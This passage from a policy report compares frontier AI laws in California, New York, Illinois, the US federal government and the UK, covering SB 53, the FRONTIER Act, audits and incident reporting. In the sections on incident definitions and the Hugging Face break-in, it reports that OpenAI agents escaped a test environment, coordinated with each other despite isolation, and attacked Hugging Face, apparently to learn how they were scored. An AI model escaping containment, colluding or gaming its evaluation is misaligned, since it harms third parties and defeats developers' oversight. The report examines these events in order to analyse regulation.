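| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency, every year | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |

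The $100 million condition in SB 1047 would have made the law narrower over time. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so a 30 percent fall in price would have let a developer train a model of that size without being covered. SB 53 has no such condition and instead places most duties on rich companies. A small company that trains a very capable model has to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, but does not have to publish a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the law that such companies might pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

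Penalties are much lower under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. A first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have cost the developer of a $140 million model up to $14 million, and a later violation up to $42 million, not counting damages. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 percent, while the EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but a rich company is unlikely to delay an important product to avoid fines of this size. Bad publicity and the attention of other regulators are probably stronger deterrents.

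Whistleblower protection survived better than most of the first bill. It covers fewer people, although other California laws still protect the rest. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a heavier burden of proof than a company faces when it releases a model.

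### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53's central requirement is that every large developer publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model can cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

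Most leading developers had already published such documents voluntarily, but they were not obliged to follow them. It is now illegal for a company to break its own framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

The drawback is that a company controls the standard it must meet and can lower it at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A precise promise is also riskier than a vague one. A developer that promises to "run 500 hours of outside testing" violates the law if it runs only 400, but one that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly violate it.

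SB 53 covers some risks from models used only inside the company, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to stop the use they describe.

### Which incidents count

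SB 53's reporting rule is much narrower than its title suggests. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

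When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, nobody appears to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. Lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely found a way out, and about what behavior the test was designed to provoke. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The escape fits that description much better than it fits the fourth definition.

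California's reporting rules have an even clearer gap for the theft of a model's weights. A developer need not report the theft unless someone dies or is injured as a result, and by then the thief may have copied the weights many times. The European Code requires signatories to report such a theft within 5 days.

### New York drops its ban on risky releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would bar the release of models that pose certain risks, much as SB 1047 would have. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

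Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and it is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

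In both states, lawmakers first passed a duty to prevent harm and ended up with a duty to disclose. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) describes a similar retreat in AI legislation generally, from broad bills that governors vetoed to narrower ones. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objects even to the narrower RAISE Act. It includes the act in a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy and complains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. That complaint is less persuasive because the act does not apply to small companies.

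### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. Its definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical to those in the other two states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Advocates sought such audits in California and New York but failed to get them.

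California's SB 53 requires anonymous internal reporting, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also credits Illinois with stronger whistleblower protection than California, but it cites these same requirements in the Illinois law, so the difference is smaller than the law firm suggests. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

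The audit is the important addition because "trust but verify" requires a way to check developers' claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't judge how far to trust a developer through transparency alone. Many relevant details, such as how a company protects its weights, are confidential for good reasons, and interpreting the rest takes expertise. An auditor who has seen the confidential material can publish a conclusion without revealing that material.

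However, an audit is only as good as the standard it uses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December 2026 panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with lax limits can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria where necessary, and to judge companies against the industry's best practice as well as the companies' own stated policies.

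Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that lawmakers there are considering compulsory audits but worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. American accounting firms had this conflict of interest before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

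California enacted laws on independent assessors in September 2026. A year earlier, SB 53 had required developers only to disclose how they used such assessors. Illinois's first audits do not start until 2028, which gives the state time to learn from California and audit firms time to hire qualified staff.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers began publishing their frameworks around that time. Anthropic, for example, published one in December 2025.

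The first public accusation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could.

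The dispute shows the law working to some extent, since an outside group could compare a company's promise with its conduct and had legal grounds to complain about the difference. It also shows how easily people can end up arguing over what the promise meant, when the company that wrote it also knows best what the model can do. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have sued OpenAI or any other developer under SB 53.

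The number of incidents developers have reported is not public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly summaries without company names, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must also advise the legislature by then on whether to change the AI law's definitions.

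The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it.

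MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed this convergence as "reverse federalism", in which states build a national standard from below. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has good reason to like the result, because complying with three nearly identical laws costs little more than complying with one, and their similarity makes a stricter law in a fourth state look like an outlier.

### How much evidence should come before a rule?

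The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 reflects a disagreement about how much a legislature should know before it restricts a technology. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts led by Bengio published in January 2025, called the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a dangerous capability may arrive before they are ready, and by then it may be too late to reduce the risk. This is a form of the Collingridge dilemma in which governments have less time to decide.

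Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should follow scientific understanding and systematic analysis, and they were wary of rules based on speculation. Rather than wait for evidence, they argued, governments should speed up its production by encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about safety, by monitoring harm afterwards, and by protecting independent researchers from legal threats. Several of them had earlier proposed agreeing in advance on which findings would justify which policies.

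Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also in 2025. They agreed that evidence is useful but argued that a high standard of proof favours the companies that hold the evidence. AI companies choose which results to publish. Researchers can study common, measurable harms more easily than unprecedented ones, so the published record makes unprecedented harms look less likely than they may be. Tobacco companies exploited calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. Casper and his colleagues concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 measures for doing so, including registration, incident reports and access for auditors.

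The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both would have supported most of SB 53, though Casper and his colleagues would have gone further on outside access. They differ mainly on what governments should do while evidence is limited. Bommasani and colleagues worry that lawmakers will overestimate the probability of a catastrophe and block useful models. Casper and his colleagues worry that lawmakers will treat that probability as zero because there is no evidence yet, the same mistake the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made about terrorism.

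Casper and his colleagues seem to describe the starting position more accurately. Waiting for evidence is only worthwhile if somebody is collecting it, and in 2024 no American law required frontier developers to do so. This is a strong argument for a disclosure law but a less clear one for SB 1047, because a duty to avoid "unreasonable" risk would still have left courts to guess at p. The best argument for SB 1047 is that its tests, audits and wider incident reports would have produced more evidence than SB 53 does, however courts interpreted its ban.

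Neither bill included responses agreed on in advance. Under SB 53, the legislature receives yearly reports, but no finding in them triggers a stricter rule. If the reports are alarming, lawmakers will have to start over with a new bill, and the companies that opposed the last strict bill can oppose that one too.

### What a regulator can learn from disclosure

Disclosure helps expose differences between companies. If four developers restrict a model once it can help a novice make a pathogen and a fifth does not, officials can ask the fifth to explain. They can also see when a company weakens its limits, and whistleblowers can tell them whether its conduct matches its documents. Over several years, incident reports could show which safeguards fail most often.

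However, SB 53 does not specify any tests, and companies cannot disclose results from tests they have not run. Published frameworks also do not show whether all companies have set their limits too high. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they remove and keep the original for five years, but the public cannot check whether the redactions are justified.

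Officials will also be tempted to read too much into a lack of incidents. Suppose ten developers fall under the law and none reports a critical incident in the first year. Even if each developer had a 26 percent chance of an incident every year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of a year without any, so the record would not rule out a risk that high at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After ten such years, the record still could not rule out an annual risk of about 3 percent per developer. By then the developers would have replaced their models many times, so the early years would be weak evidence about the latest systems.

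Less serious failures are more common and so provide more information. Nuclear plant operators learned a lot from sharing reports of near misses after Three Mile Island, but SB 53 excludes most near misses. Two of its four definitions of a reportable incident require a death or injury, and a third requires a catastrophe. Requiring developers to report stolen weights and escapes from test environments, even when nobody is hurt, would probably give California more information than any other small change to the law.

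## The US federal government: from removing rules to considering new ones

By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had regulated frontier AI, but Congress had passed no law on the subject. During 2025 the federal government removed the few duties it had placed on developers and tried to stop states from adding others. In 2026 a model with unusual hacking skills, and then a break-in carried out by OpenAI's agents, made officials in both parties more willing to consider federal rules.

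### A reporting duty that one signature ended

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model. California adopted a similar disclosure rule two years later, but it required companies to report to the public instead of the government.

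The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation followed a change of president rather than a change in the evidence about AI. Executive orders do not need approval from Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

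The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly permissive. Its roughly 90 measures aimed to remove rules, speed up permits for data centres and export American technology. But the plan also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for national security threats. The office works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so it can test only what they agree to share.

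### Trying to override the states without a statute

A valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to use preemption to ban state AI laws for ten years through a clause in a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

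Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. He is right that an order cannot do this by itself. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress had passed no act on frontier AI.

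In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Political pressure achieved more than these legal theories. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a state law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The governor signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled. Lawmakers had already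 postponed the original law once, so the lawsuit may only have sped up its replacement. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois survived.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a goal close to that of the 1997 internet policy. In doing so, it tacitly admitted that the December order could not establish such a standard. The request also shows that leaving companies free to act can require restricting other governments, since each of the fifty states could otherwise set its own conditions on developers.

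### Claude Mythos Preview and the idea of clearance

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital's engineers find and repair a hole in their network, or help a criminal find the same hole and break in. Who gets access first therefore matters, even if the model does exactly what its users ask. The House Republican Policy Committee warns in a briefing paper, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that AI can now discover unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations "with minimal human input".

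The White House reportedly considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing their most capable models. It publicly denied that it was overseeing models at all, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). In late May it invited AI executives to the signing of an order, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June.

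The signed version combines classified tests run by the National Security Agency with a review period before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer gives the government access to a powerful model first, then gives early access to trusted partners, who use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The length of the government's head start was disputed. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

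All of this is voluntary. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Drug companies also face a 30-day wait before their first human trial of a drug, but the Food and Drug Administration can halt that trial. Under the June order, a developer could still release a model after 30 days even if officials had found that it posed a grave danger.

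Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary process, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But a company may find it hard to refuse a government that buys its products and controls its exports. Informal pressure can delay a release as effectively as a licensing requirement can, and the White House's improvised vetting lacked the clear procedures of drug approval.

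### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

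The June order would have done little about this, because it covers finished models, not ones still in testing. Supporters of new legislation immediately cited the incident. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," said Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A developer can report only what it has noticed, so a reporting deadline is of limited use unless the developer also monitors its own systems well.

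### Developers who asked to slow down

Some of the pressure for restraint came from the industry, in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

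A company can invite evaluators in on its own, but slowing the industry requires its rivals to act too. If it alone holds back a model, it loses customers and barely reduces the danger, just as a ban on superintelligence achieves little if some countries don't join. Competitors that agree to hold products back could also break antitrust law unless the government permits the agreement.

Critics suspect the leading companies of protecting their own position. If every company slows down, the leaders stay ahead and newcomers have less chance to catch up. Audits and evaluators also take a larger share of a small company's budget. These concerns are a good reason to look closely at who would have to obey a new rule, though they are weaker for rules that cover only companies spending billions. The companies' warnings could also be correct even if the companies profit from them.

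The other common objection is that China would gain. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Trump administration treats advanced AI as part of a strategic competition with China. If American developers stop for six months while Chinese developers carry on, the American lead shrinks by up to six months. That could erase a three-month lead but not a one-year lead, so the strength of the objection depends on the size of the lead, which is disputed. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. The cooperation between countries that Amodei calls for would answer the objection only if each side could check what the other is doing.

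Trump was not persuaded, and said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a developer that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment. California law, by contrast, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

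### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June they published a 269-page draft bill on AI in general. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they divided it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the part about catastrophic risks as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

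The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations) | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
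| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

California applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill uses two thresholds, spending and revenue, and a company has to meet both. It would reach a start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million. If that start-up had sold almost nothing, it would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used an extremely capable model internally.

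The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This would fix a weakness of the California law, which lets each company control the standard it has to meet. The bill's registration requirement is undemanding. A large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a statement, but the statement covers owners and contact details, and officials may not reject it because a model is dangerous.

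The under secretary must also reconsider the computing threshold at least every two years, but may only raise it. That is a strange restriction, because developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed halves every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Congress would have to pass another law to bring models with that capability back under the rules.

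### Benefits that outweigh a catastrophe

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster on the scale set by California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident). The model must also have done one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources;
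- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so military use is largely exempt. It also excludes falls in share prices and harm that builds up through many small incidents.

Unlike the California law and the European Code of Practice, the bill defines how much risk is too much. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the comparison of expected costs that regulators make when they know the probabilities. A model that brings $20 billion of benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass if the chance of the catastrophe were below 0.2 percent. Somebody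 therefore has to estimate that chance, and two careful verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

Another problem, which better estimates would not solve, is that the standard could allow a very useful model to carry risks that its developer could cheaply remove, unless the under secretary's minimum requirements prevented it. Suppose the same model has an expected catastrophic loss of $15 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that loss. The model passes without the safeguard because $20 billion is more than $15 billion. Under the ordinary test of reasonable care, however, the developer should pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $7.5 billion, and the nuclear rule of "as low as reasonably achievable" would lead to the same answer.

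### Private verifiers with a public licence

Congress would require each very large developer to hire a private "independent verification organization", licensed by the government, to examine it, rather than having officials do so. An applicant for a licence would describe the tests it will use, how it will keep them up to date and how it will get faults corrected. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

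Once hired, the verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes how it will correct any faults.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
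4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must say so within a week. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions stop being true.

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this approach, argues that the approach avoids writing one testing method into law. Verifiers can compete to improve their methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any verifier whose work fails. Revocation is probably the best safeguard in the design. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the AI models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

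Verifiers still have an incentive to please developers, who choose and pay them. There are so few very large developers that losing one client could ruin a verification firm. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, since a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without this protection, few firms might take the work, because one claim could bankrupt them, but the protection also removes a strong reason to be careful.

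The more basic gap is that the bill does not forbid a developer from releasing a model that its verifier has found inadequate. The under secretary's rules could require corrections in some circumstances, and courts can fine a developer that fails to respond. But only an emergency order can clearly stop a release, and that requires a much higher level of danger.

The system would also start slowly. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, and developers get a year after the first suitable verifier receives its licence, for a total of about 18 months even without delays. At the slowest of METR's estimated rates of progress, models would by then handle tasks about seven times as long as when the bill became law.

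### Incident deadlines and emergency powers

The bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. California normally allows 15 days. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's because it includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model even when nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably qualify as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The public would get only yearly summaries without company names, starting in January 2028.

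The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary bears the burden of proof. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with new findings. Courts can review a final order but generally not a provisional one, so a developer wrongly suspended could wait weeks for court review.

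These powers are precautionary and temporary, which limits the harm if the government restricts too much or too little. They are also broader than any state's powers. An order would apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its output. It would not bind third parties who already have copies of published weights.

Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it, but wilful violators also face up to ten years in prison. The trigger is loosely worded because "imminent" here means a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can be present for years before any harm is near. When the power is used, if ever, could therefore depend on how cautious the secretary is.

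One clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials improvised vetting for that reason, though the government could still control exports for other reasons.

### Which state laws would give way

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, protections for children and control over what their own agencies buy.

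The federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, a state could not require its developer to report incidents, and no federal rule would either. The three areas the ban covers do not obviously include a plain duty to avoid causing a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a state might be unable to require a safety report but still be free to ban unreasonably risky releases, as California's legislature tried to do in 2024, though the federal bill's sponsors almost certainly did not intend to allow that.

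The June draft's transparency and audit rules, and its freeze on state laws, would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill has no such clause. That would give companies more certainty, but the bill's block on state laws would be permanent unless Congress acted.

### Objections to the bill

Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times. A safety group complains in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft does too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the July bill an improvement that still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)).

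State lawmakers object mainly to losing the power to respond. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Fiefia, one of the signers, at the December panel that Keith covered. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is closer to the July bill than his criticism suggests, though his own Utah bill also covered catastrophic risk.

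Industry wants preemption to go further. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on the group's assumptions about adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act would displace only a narrow group of them. Matt Schruers, who runs the association, makes a better argument by citing laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it.

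### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The poll is weaker evidence of support for frontier rules than it appears because, as Landes notes, local votes on data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

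On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the bill's ban on state rules into "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go beyond it. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would override a state's 15-day deadline, but not a 24-hour one. Other rules are harder to rank by strictness than deadlines. A court might have to decide whether a yearly audit by a strict auditor protects people more than an audit every six months by a lenient one. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which they wanted a federal law to end.

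Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Trahan's version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of November, she had published only a summary, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

Three other members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of their own, different bill in November. The bills by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar are far stricter. They would ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Landes. Europe uses the same threshold, which many ordinary models now exceed, but crossing it there adds paperwork,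 while under these bills it would stop a project.

Opinion in Washington has shifted considerably since January 2025, but federal law has changed little. The White House went from cancelling reporting requirements to asking for early access to models, and both a Republican president and the leading developers now accept outside auditors in principle. No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model, publish a safety framework or report an escape. The June order and the September accord are voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act has not become law. Federal law therefore requires less of frontier developers than it did in 2024, when the Biden order was in force. The binding rules in the US are still state laws, which the administration tried to stop.

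Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. It will be hard to win those votes for a bill that leaves strict state laws in place, but a bill that removes those laws may lose Democratic votes.

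## The United Kingdom and China: acting in steps without a general AI law

Britain, like the United States, has no national law on frontier AI. The British government promised one in 2024 but has not introduced it. China has no general AI statute either. Without such laws, Britain has built a well-funded institute that tests the most powerful models but cannot order developers to do anything. China's regulators have issued a series of narrow, binding rules, often soon after a new kind of AI product became popular.

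### Existing regulators and five principles

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, without a new law or a new regulator. The principles were safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. For example, a bank that used AI to judge loans would answer to the financial regulator, and the maker of a tool for reading medical scans would answer to the medicines regulator. The government expected to make considering the principles a legal duty for regulators later, if that proved necessary.

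The approach still has supporters. Lord Harper, a member of the government that adopted it, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that he opposed a single AI regulator and that existing regulators should apply the principles alongside their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One advantage of this approach is that a financial regulator, for example, knows more about loans than a new AI agency would.

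But nobody in this scheme is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before a company puts it to a particular use. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 regulators have duties relating to AI and none deals only with AI. Regulators also lack money. In February 2024 the government gave them £10 million to build up their AI expertise. Split equally among 13, that is about £770,000 each, enough for a small team.

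### The AI Security Institute

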